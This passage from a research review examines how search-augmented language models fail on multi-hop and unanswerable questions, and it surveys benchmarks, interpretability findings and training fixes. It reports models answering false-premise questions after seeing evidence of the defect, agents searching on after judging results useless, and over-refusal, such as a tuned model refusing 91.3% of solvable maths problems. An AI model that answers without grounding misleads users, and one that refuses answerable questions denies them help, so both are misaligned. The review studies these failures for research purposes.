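|---|---|---|
| A gold passage was never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error or premature answer | 52 | 138 |
| Agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

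A different retriever gave a similar result. The agent found more of the evidence, reducing cases of missing evidence from 383 to 274, but total errors fell only from 577 to 572.

The table probably exaggerates how much evidence the register recovered. Wei and colleagues call an answer premature if the model marked an entry as resolved while a gold passage was still missing. Without a register there are no such marks, so they count the same mistake as missing evidence. If the register left the number of errors made with full evidence at 52, the other 86 cases in that row also lacked a passage, and the number of errors with missing evidence actually fell from 382 to 320.

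The overall benefit on MuSiQue is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, accuracy with the register is 50.2%, which implies 498 wrong answers rather than 533. The evidence is better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% although the agent retrieved about the same amount of text. Keeping a list seems to help an agent search for the right thing, but it can't ensure that the agent judges the results correctly, because the same model decides when an entry is resolved.

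### Unanimous wrong answers

An agent that follows the wrong name can collect documents that agree with each other but all concern the wrong person. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) studied a related problem, retrieval-state lock-in, in pipelines that retrieve nearly the same material each time they receive the same question. Lock-in undermines a common way of measuring confidence, which is to sample several answers and check whether they agree.

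The probability of a reply r to a question q depends on the context c that the retriever supplies:

p(r | q) = Σ p(c | q) · p(r | q, c), summed over the possible contexts c

If the retriever almost always returns one context c*, the distribution of sampled answers r to a question q is close to p(r | q, c*). Further samples then show how much the model's wording varies given that context, but not whether the context is wrong. For example, one question asks which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the retriever kept returning material about Ramesses II, and all five sampled answers named Ramesses.

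Julka sampled five answers per question from GPT-4o-mini on six test sets covering medicine and general knowledge. With ordinary vector search, 59% of the 280 wrong answers were unanimous across samples. With a retriever that follows links between entities in a knowledge graph, 42% of the 339 wrong answers were unanimous. More sampling helped little. With 20 samples, 68% of vector search's errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA were still unanimous. These figures are upper bounds on lock-in, because a model can also be consistently wrong when its documents are good.

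Lock-in can also occur when the retriever repeatedly returns nothing and the model answers from memory. This caused most of the unanimous errors in a stress test that removed the graph system's fallback methods. But in normal operation, the system retrieved some material in all 89 unanimous errors for which Julka had a record of the retrieval route.

Julka then accepted an answer only if the samples largely agreed, the passages did not contradict it on balance, and the graph connected it to the question. Accepted answers were 91.9% accurate, compared with 69.7% for all answers, but only 7.7% of answers were accepted. Outside the clinical test set Julka used to tune the graph check, 31 of 38 accepted answers were right. A search agent could escape lock-in by trying a different query, but it would first need some sign that its evidence was wrong.

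### HopRefusalBench

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 889 questions that have no answer, unlike the questions in the studies above. The defect is in the question itself, whereas MuSiQue makes a question unanswerable by removing passages. Of the 889 questions, 486 have a false premise, 317 have no known answer and 86 leave out something essential, such as who "we" refers to.

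The researchers also varied where the defect occurs. They joined faulty single-step questions to chains of linked Wikipedia pages, making questions of two to five steps. These examples paraphrase three of those questions.

| Position of the defect | Questions | Example | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 216 | What is the most valuable team in the league of Bo Jackson's current team? | Jackson retired from professional sport in the 1990s |
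| Middle step | 231 | What is the official language of the country hosting the 2050 edition of the games that Eritrea first entered in Sydney? | The 2050 host is unknown |
| Last step | 442 | When did the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica* release his first number-one pop hit? | Isaac Newton had no pop hits |

Each agent could make up to eight searches, each returning three documents. A judge model, GLM-5.1, then sorted the results into four main classes, illustrated here with the Newton question.

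| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct refusal: gives the right reason, corrects the premise or asks for the missing detail | "That is Isaac Newton, who never had a pop hit." |
| Pseudo-refusal: gives a wrong or vague reason, or gets stuck on a valid step | "I couldn't identify the scientist." |
| Hallucination: answers as if the question were sound | "It came out on 23 May 1980." |
| Search exhaustion: uses all eight searches and gives no reply | No text |

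GPT-5.4 gave the third kind of reply. Its first search returned enough to identify Isaac Newton and show that a pop hit did not fit him. It could have stopped there, but it generated another 15,248 tokens, switched to the singer Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

#### Results

Xie and colleagues tested ten models with and without search. The last column gives the share of correct refusals without search that were no longer correct refusals with search.

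| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | Hallucination, search | Search exhaustion | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% | 36.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% | 46.5% |
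| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% | 64.2% |

Search lowered the rate of correct refusal for every model except Qwen3.5-397B. It also rescued some failures, turning 4.2% to 16.9% of them into correct refusals. The two effects combine as follows:

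rate with search = rate without · (1 − overturned) + (1 − rate without) · rescued

For Qwen3.6-27B, this gives 0.344 × 0.327 + 0.656 × 0.075 = 0.162. Each model ran each question once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

Kimi-K2.5's responses to the Bo Jackson question show how search can turn a refusal into an answer. Without search, the model pointed out that Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it had learned that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox. It treated this role as membership of the team and answered the question.

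In the models whose correct refusals fell most, most of the decline came from runs that never produced a reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused correctly in 17.0% of all runs with search, but in 32% of those that ended with a reply, about the same as its 31.6% without search. The questions it finished may have been easier. The researchers did not ask for a final reply after the eighth search. A product that did might get more refusals, more hallucinations or both.

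All ten models did best when the defect was in the last step. Qwen3.5-397B refused correctly on 55.4% of those questions, compared with 31.2% when the defect was in a middle step and 29.6% when it was in the first. Questions with an early defect ask about something further along the chain, which may draw attention away from the faulty step. The types of defect don't explain the gap between middle-step and last-step defects, because false premises make up 59% of both groups. Question length may explain some of the gap, since a defect in the middle needs at least one step on either side, and the models generally did worse on longer questions.

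The models also did best on false premises (17.1% to 59.0% correct) and worst on underspecified questions (1.2% to 11.6%). A document can contradict a false premise, but few documents say that a fact is unknown or that a question is too vague. The standard for underspecified questions is also strict. One asks what criteria "we" had to meet when adopting the euro instead of the pound. Without search, Qwen3.5-397B answered as if "we" meant the United Kingdom, noted that the country had not adopted the euro, and listed the criteria. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination, although some users would find it helpful.

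#### Missing the defect or ignoring it

When the models refused, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mainly with committing to a refusal, rather than with identifying the reason for it, but their search records only partly support this.

The judge looked for the first point in each run where a document exposed the defect or the model stated it. Depending on the model, 40.7% to 60.4% of runs that ended with a reply contained such a point. GPT-5.4 reached one in 40.7% of these runs and refused correctly in 25.2%. Evidence of the defect therefore appeared in only about a fifth of the runs it got wrong, since (40.7 − 25.2) / (100 − 25.2) = 0.21. The same calculation gives at most 36% for any of the ten models. In most failures that ended with a reply, the agent had not come across the defect, perhaps because it was searching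 for an answer and never checked whether the question made sense.

In the remaining failures, the agent had the information it needed but didn't act on it. When a retrieved document had exposed the defect, the models kept searching and then answered anyway in 15.8% to 42.4% of cases. Kimi-K2.5 kept searching in 57.9% of the runs where a document had exposed the defect, and generated 10,321 more tokens on average.

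#### Limits of the benchmark

The prompt contained only the question. An instruction to refuse when necessary would probably have raised the scores. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler questions with the same three kinds of defect. Prompts that encouraged models to consider refusing raised correct refusals by 11.5 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Without such prompts, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%, so the harm to refusal is not specific to multi-hop questions.

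HopRefusalBench also switched off the models' thinking modes, so its results may not hold for agents that reason at length. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but switching to a 2019 copy raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by only 1.6 points. In an audit, 80 of 89 questions met the main quality criteria. A human reviewer agreed with the judge, GLM-5.1, on 75 of 86 outcome labels (87.2%) and, in 41 of 43 runs, on whether evidence of the defect had appeared. GLM-5.1 was also one of the models tested, but it came last, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

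### Judging evidence and acting on the judgement

An agent may keep searching either because it overrates its results or because it continues despite judging them useless. To separate these explanations, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, made the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions. Agents had eight actions to answer a HotpotQA question. After each search, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, in a copy of the conversation kept out of the agent's context.

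The seven agents labelled useless search results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five useless results in a row, however, five of the seven each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step to find out what makes agents stop searching. An agent that responds to accumulating failures should answer more often when every result so far has been useless than when an earlier one was useful. The four open models did the opposite. Telling the three smallest models their action limit made them answer, but mostly on their last action, and when the limit was doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth. They also didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that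 partly responded to the evidence without help.

A program that forced an answer after five useless results improved success for most models. In a sample of 100 questions with a permanently broken source, Claude Sonnet 5's success rose from 40% to 51%. But because the search tool was broken, these answers came from memory and were ungrounded. An agent restricted to its documents should refuse at that point, but the scoring gave no credit for refusing.

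Unrelated paragraphs are also easier to recognise than the near misses that real searches return. When the tool instead returned the right pages with the supporting facts removed, the models called the results useless 76% to 97% of the time. After five such judgements in a row, they still answered only 5% to 21% of questions.

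## Measurements inside the model

When a model answers "Aldby" although its documents don't give the birthplace, the reply doesn't show what went wrong. The model may not have detected that the information was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in the numbers the model computes while producing its reply. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

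A language model represents each token of its prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector's value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the prompt's final token into a probability for every possible next token, so this state determines how the reply begins.

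Layers contain attention heads and feed-forward networks. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and adds information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to the weights. Just before the model answers the Norwick question, a head might give most of its weight to "Dunmere" or to "Aldby". A document's text can reach the answer only through attention. Feed-forward networks process one token at a time, and earlier research links them to facts stored during training.

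Comparing hidden states across prompts can show that a network separates two situations even when its replies don't. To test whether that separation causes anything, researchers have to change a hidden state or switch off a component and see whether the output changes.

### How documents shift the hidden state

Yeh and Li recorded the final prompt token's hidden state in Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They took 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (obscure facts) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps). For each model, they classed a question as easy if the model could answer it without documents and hard otherwise. They then added one relevant, distracting or random document to the prompt.

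Random documents changed the model's internal state the most, even though relevant documents bring new information. Yeh and Li trained a simple classifier to separate the states with a document from those without, and measured how far the states lay from the dividing line. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average distance was 0.78 with random documents and 0.31 with relevant ones. The order was the same for the other two models. The further a document moved the state from its no-document position, the more often the model refused.

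In Llama4, prompts with relevant, distracting and random documents looked alike at layer 12. By layer 23, prompts with random documents formed their own cluster, but those with relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and even then separated only partly. This fits the models' behaviour, since they gave more wrong answers with distractors than with random text.

Yeh and Li conclude from the small shifts that relevant documents mostly confirm what a model already knows and have too little influence on hard questions. Their accuracy figures cast some doubt on the second claim. With a relevant document, Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of hard TriviaQA questions, all of which it had by definition failed without one, so a small shift can evidently change the answer. The size of a shift may mostly reflect whether the model will refuse or answer, rather than which answer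 it will give.

They also report that one relevant document keeps the state stable when three distractors accompany it. On TriviaQA, a classifier could distinguish Gemma's states with and without the distractors only 66% of the time, where 50% is chance, but Gemma's accuracy on easy questions still fell from 90.4% to 82.6%. On StrategyQA, the classifier succeeded 98% of the time. Yeh and Li suggest that developers may not need to filter search results aggressively. That advice suits Gemma better than Llama4, whose accuracy on hard TriviaQA questions fell from 62.8% with a relevant document to 43.8% with all 20 search results.

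These results are correlational, because Yeh and Li changed only the prompts. A link between the final state and refusal is also partly to be expected, since that state produces the first word of the refusal. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) comes closer to a causal test in a related setting, where retrieved text partly contradicts the model's instructions. It replaced hidden states during a run and found that the state early in the answer strongly affected which answer the model preferred.

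### What instruction tuning does to refusal

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions. Yeh and Li tested the base and tuned versions of Gemma and Llama4. In the base versions, random documents did not produce the distinct shift in the hidden state seen in the tuned versions, and refusals were much rarer. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and refused replies for Gemma on TriviaQA.

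| Question and document | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 |
| Easy, distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 |
| Easy, random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 |
| Hard, relevant | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| Hard, distracting | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
| Hard, random | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

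Tuning sharply reduced missed refusals, in which the model answers when it should refuse. On hard questions with a random document, the base model answered 81.0% of the time and the tuned model 1.9%. With a distractor document, the rate fell from 87.2% to 25.8%. The answers the tuned model still gave with a distractor were ungrounded, and nearly all were wrong.

Gemma's false refusals fell on TriviaQA but rose on StrategyQA. With a relevant document, it refused slightly fewer easy TriviaQA questions, and its refusal rate on hard ones fell from 11.9% to 7.0%. On StrategyQA, the rate rose from 9.1% to 15.8% on easy questions and from 13.2% to 20.3% on hard ones. Llama4's base version refused at most 0.6% of questions with a relevant document, while its tuned version refused 1.3% to 8.5%, depending on the dataset and difficulty. Some of these refusals may be justified, because Yeh and Li also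 counted documents with only part of the evidence as relevant.

For users who don't restrict the model to its documents, the main drawback of tuning was reduced access to the model's memory. With a random document, the tuned Gemma answered 1.7% of easy questions correctly, compared with 89.4% for the base model. With a distractor, the tuned model answered 29.7% of easy questions wrongly, almost twice the base model's rate. Tuning seems to have made Gemma depend on the document even when the document was misleading and the model's memory was right.

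The size of the effect varies by model. The tuned Llama4 still answered 38.7% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly when given a random document. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the tuning matters, because the two versions of a model differ in everything the developer did after the first stage of training.

### Copying from documents and recalling from memory

A popular explanation of ungrounded answers is that the model's memory overrides the retrieved documents. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two influences separately in Llama 2 7B, using responses in which human annotators had marked unsupported content.

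Their context score takes the 10% of document tokens to which an attention head gives most weight, averages their hidden states and measures how similar the result is to the hidden state of the word being written. Their memory score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next word. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones, while feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher memory scores in unfaithful responses. ReDeEP combines the two into a detector, with weights α and β:

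hallucination score = α · memory score − β · context score

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that an unfaithful response gets a higher score than a faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. On the RAGTruth collection, ReDeEP's better version reached 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The best other methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the same models.

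Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy text, and amplified the late feed-forward networks. This disturbed the model's predictions of faithful responses more than doing the same to other components. The result shows that these components matter for faithful answers, but it doesn't show what goes wrong when an undamaged model gives an unfaithful answer. In a more direct test of the theory, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks when the detector's score passed a threshold. GPT-4o judged the resulting text somewhat more truthful.

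Later detectors build on this design. *InterpDetect* (2025), for example, reuses the two scores. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that ReDeEP needs a new choice of heads and layers for each model and dataset, and that nobody had checked whether its scores measure reliance on documents and memory. They measure reliance on documents by swapping in random ones and seeing how much the next-word probabilities change. They measure reliance on memory by how late in the stack of layers the prediction settles. Both scores passed basic checks, such as a higher document score when the model had documents than when it had none, but the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even small differences would have passed.

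The table compares AUCs from their experiments. The first column of scores is for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which does not depend on a theory about copying and memory.

| Dataset and model | Uncertainty | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
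| HalluRAG, Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA performed best or nearly best throughout, but for Llama 2 7B on HalluRAG it barely outperformed a plain uncertainty measure. A detector's good performance is therefore weak evidence that the explanation behind it is correct.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, dispute that this explanation holds for citations. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and compared correct citations with unsupported ones. The feed-forward networks changed the hidden state more when the citation was correct, the opposite of what ReDeEP suggests. However, ReDeEP measures changes in the predicted word, while Dassen and colleagues measured the length of the vector that the network adds, and only at the citation number.

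Their detector reached an AUC of up to 0.737, compared with 0.536 to 0.668 for their version of ReDeEP, but only a third of the citations it flagged in the larger model's reports were unsupported. They also argue that larger models coordinate attention and memory differently, but their evidence comes from two models, and the key measure reversed under only one of three classifiers. They didn't change the models' internal states, so their results can't establish that memory helps a model cite correctly.

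### Switching off attention heads

The causal evidence for distraction is stronger. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If a prompt mentions that bananas are white inside and then asks about mangoes, "white" becomes a more likely answer. The probability of such words often rose 10- to 100-fold, though usually from a very low level. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

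Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible and identified 3% to 10% of them, depending on the type of fact. When they set the output of those heads to zero, the models responded much as they did without the distracting text. This supports one part of the explanation for why distractors do harm, which is that the Lund passage makes "Aldby" more likely simply by containing it, before any confusion between the two architects.

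Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, asked whether each type of fact has its own heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" and measured its preference for the right word over the distractor:

recovery = rise in the preference after switching off heads / fall in the preference caused by the distractor

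A recovery of 1 means that the distractor's effect is cancelled. A search using all 19 types of relation together found 80 attention heads, about 8% of the total, and switching them off gave an average recovery of 1.46 across the types. Switching off heads found separately for each type gave 1.40, while switching off heads that the separate searches rarely found gave 0.08. Much of the effect therefore depends on a shared set of heads, although heads found for one type of relation still worked best on that type.

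These experiments changed the model's internal state and got the predicted result, but they used single-sentence distractors and measured the model's preference between two words. Zheng and Shi counted only cases where the distractor had done measurable harm. A RAG system also needs its model to copy from documents, and their checks that useful copying survives covered only simple tasks. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

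### Reading sufficiency from the hidden state

Other researchers use a model's internal activations to detect whether the documents are sufficient. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models increasingly long portions of texts and labelled a portion sufficient once it included all the gold evidence. They then trained small classifiers (probes) on the output of individual attention heads to predict this label. Combining the best heads gave F1 scores of 87 to 91. Asking the models directly whether they had enough information gave F1 scores of 53 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 83 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

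Length could explain part of the probes' success, because a longer portion of a text is more likely to include the evidence. If the evidence is equally likely to end anywhere in the text, a rule that labels a portion sufficient whenever it is longer than half the text has an F1 of about 75. The probes scored higher, but their margin over this rule is much smaller than their margin over chance.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, used a test that avoids this problem, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about given passages. Their method needs almost no training. They average the hidden states h of sufficient examples and of insufficient ones, and take the difference as a direction d:

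d = mean(h with sufficient context) − mean(h with insufficient context)

score = d · h

A low score means the context is probably insufficient. The table gives the share of correct judgements for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets. "New dataset" means the method had learned from one of the other datasets.

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
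| Small network trained to alter hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuned model (LoRA) | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The trained methods did best on data like their training data but did worse than asking the model on new data, probably because they had learned features specific to one dataset. The fixed direction's advantage over asking the model depended on the questions. On SQuAD 2.0 both scored 85.6%, while on the full MuSiQue set the fixed direction scored 70.0% and asking the model scored 53.5%, close to chance. The hidden state therefore contained information about multi-hop gaps that the model's answers mostly did not reflect.

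Luo and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score, which works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. Developers of a deployed system wouldn't know that share, and a wrong guess would cause more answerable questions to be classified as unanswerable, or the reverse.

### From detecting a gap to refusing

If hidden states carry information about missing evidence, models might still answer because that information has too little effect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no known answer. Just before the reply begins, they compared the score of the likeliest word that would start an answer with that of the likeliest word that would start a refusal:

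margin = highest answer score − highest refusal score

A positive margin means the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the actual reply 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

Because each component adds to the hidden state, the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from attention heads and feed-forward networks. The researchers searched for the components that mattered most by learning which ones they could turn down while preserving the distinction between answering and refusing. Typically about 5% of components remained. Those promoting an answer tended to be in earlier layers, and those promoting refusal in later ones.

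Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group up to threefold. They also trained a separate classifier on the components' contributions to determine whether to refuse, without altering the model.

| Condition | Missed refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Refusal-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
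| Separate classifier | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

(The 24.5% follows from the classifier's overall accuracy of 81.4%, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.)

The amplification results show that these components causally influence the decision to refuse. But amplifying them reduced one type of error while increasing the other, much as a stricter instruction can. The classifier reduced both, mainly false refusals, so the components contain information that the model doesn't fully use when deciding whether to refuse.

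Nguyen and colleagues describe missed refusals as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the corrective signal arrives late and is too weak. The evidence for this is mixed. Switching off the answer-promoting components should have produced more refusals, but it mostly turned refusals into answers and made the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. The classifier was also wrong on almost a fifth of the questions, despite having direct access to the internal signals. In some of those cases, the model may have contained no clear signal that the evidence was missing.

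## Trials of training, prompting and filtering

Trials of remedies also provide evidence about causes. If a single change to a system removes a failure, whatever was changed had contributed to it. But a remedy can replace one error with another, so researchers also have to count the correct answers lost and the questions the system needlessly refuses.

### Training on distractors

Language models of 2023 had seldom seen retrieved passages in training. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) suspected that this made irrelevant passages more harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, training it further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on 1,000 Natural Questions items, each paired with equal probability with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question. The target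 was always the correct answer. They trained two other versions on multi-hop questions, for which GPT-3 wrote out the intermediate steps.

The researchers compared these models with others they had fine-tuned without passages or with only the top results. The table shows the average advantage of the mixed training in points.

| Passage supplied in the test | Over training without passages | Over training with top results only |
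|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Training with irrelevant passages therefore helped mainly when the test passage was random. With real search results, training on top results worked almost as well, perhaps because some top results are also irrelevant.

Using a larger model did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning. On Natural Questions without retrieval, Llama-2-70B scored 38.4% without fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned 13B model scored 34.1%. When the models were given the top search result, the 13B model scored 45.7% and the 70B model scored at most 42.4%.

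Yoran and colleagues also tried prompting the untrained model with a few worked examples. It scored more than 2 points lower on average when the examples included top search results than when they included no passages, even when the test also supplied top results. The researchers suggest that such examples teach a model to rely too much on the text it receives. By contrast, asking a model to recite the relevant evidence before answering had helped in some of the long-prompt experiments.

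Amiraz and colleagues used harder passages. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. The passages came from ordinary search, search with reranking, or their collection of highly distracting passages. In the distracting set, half the questions had one relevant passage and four distractors, and the other half had five distractors. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy first with a relevant passage in the test prompt, then without one.

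| Test set | No fine-tuning | Reranked search results | Distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.7% / 12.8% | 63.2% / 19.9% | 59.8% / 32.0% |
| PopQA | 61.3% / 8.7% | 75.1% / 18.0% | 71.2% / 21.6% |
| TriviaQA | 86.4% / 39.8% | 87.5% / 58.4% | 87.0% / 68.9% |
| WebQA | 53.8% / 19.0% | 59.6% / 30.4% | 59.7% / 36.8% |

The largest overall improvement over training on search results was 7.6 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on WebQA (the paper's abstract gives 7.5%). The 8B model's advantage over reranked results came entirely from prompts without a relevant passage, except for 0.1 points on WebQA. When the prompt did contain a relevant passage, training on distractors lowered its score by up to 3.9 points.

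In half of the distracting examples, no passage contained the answer, but the training target was still the correct answer. The model was therefore learning to ignore the documents and answer from memory. That helps a user who wants any correct answer, but for a user who restricts the model to the documents, it trains the model to answer when it should refuse. Training with Yoran and colleagues' random passages has the same drawback. Amiraz and colleagues did not measure refusals. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of harder distractors, because the share of questions without evidence was fixed in one training set and depended on the retriever in the others.

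### Training on "I don't know"

An alternative is to train the model to answer "I don't know" when the evidence is missing. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 training questions from each of two multi-hop benchmarks. In one version of the training data, they replaced the answers to 400 random questions with "I don't know". In another, they replaced 400 answers to questions with insufficient context. A third version kept all the original answers. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and refused replies.

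| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 59.4 / 11.8 | 46.6 / 44.2 / 9.2 |
| Original answers | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0 | 43.4 / 56.6 / 0 |
| "I don't know" for random questions | 23.0 / 75.8 / 1.2 | 41.6 / 57.6 / 0.8 |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 / 74.8 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 56.8 / 2.0 |

Every kind of fine-tuning reduced refusals, including the two meant to increase them. Adding "I don't know" examples kept a few refusals that training on answers alone eliminated, but it lowered correct answers on MuSiQue by 8.4 points.

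The training data probably explain part of this failure. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions that Joren and colleagues drew from had sufficient context, so a sample of 2,000 would include roughly 1,120 without it. Changing the answers to 400 of those to "I don't know" left about 720 examples that still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. Results also varied greatly during training, and the researchers kept the version with the most correct answers, a rule that gives no credit for refusing. Their trial shows that a small share of "I don't know" examples is not enough, but it doesn't rule out supervised training.

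Another risk is that the model learns to refuse everything unfamiliar. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a method called R-Tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was correct. The model then refused 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83.0% of them before this training.

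Preference training, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable, may work better than training a model to imitate example replies. Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo-2 models trained in these two ways on the single-document version of RefusalBench. The preference-trained models had higher refusal accuracy at every size, with the largest improvement, 3.4-fold, at 7 billion parameters. They also answered more questions correctly at every size except 7 billion, so better refusal did not generally mean fewer correct answers. However, even the best of these models had low refusal accuracy, and some of the improvement may be in naming defects rather than in detecting them.

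### Rewarding refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies and learns from the score each one receives. By changing only the reward, researchers can directly test the argument by Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing.

Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. Both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gives −1 for a refusal, and the second gives 0. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and the training method computes an advantage for each:

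advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

It then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the passage on Boyle's birth is missing and the model writes one refusal and one "Aldby", both score −1 under the first reward, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing. The second reward gives an average of −0.5 and advantages of +1 for the refusal and −1 for "Aldby", which encourages refusal. If both gold passages are present and the group contains two correct answers and a refusal, the second reward gives an average of 2/3 and the refusal an advantage of about −1.4, which discourages refusal. A refusal scores above the group average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the threshold of 0.5 for a penalty of k = 1.

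The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark for RAG, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average results with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
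| Reinforcement, refusal scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement, refusal scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

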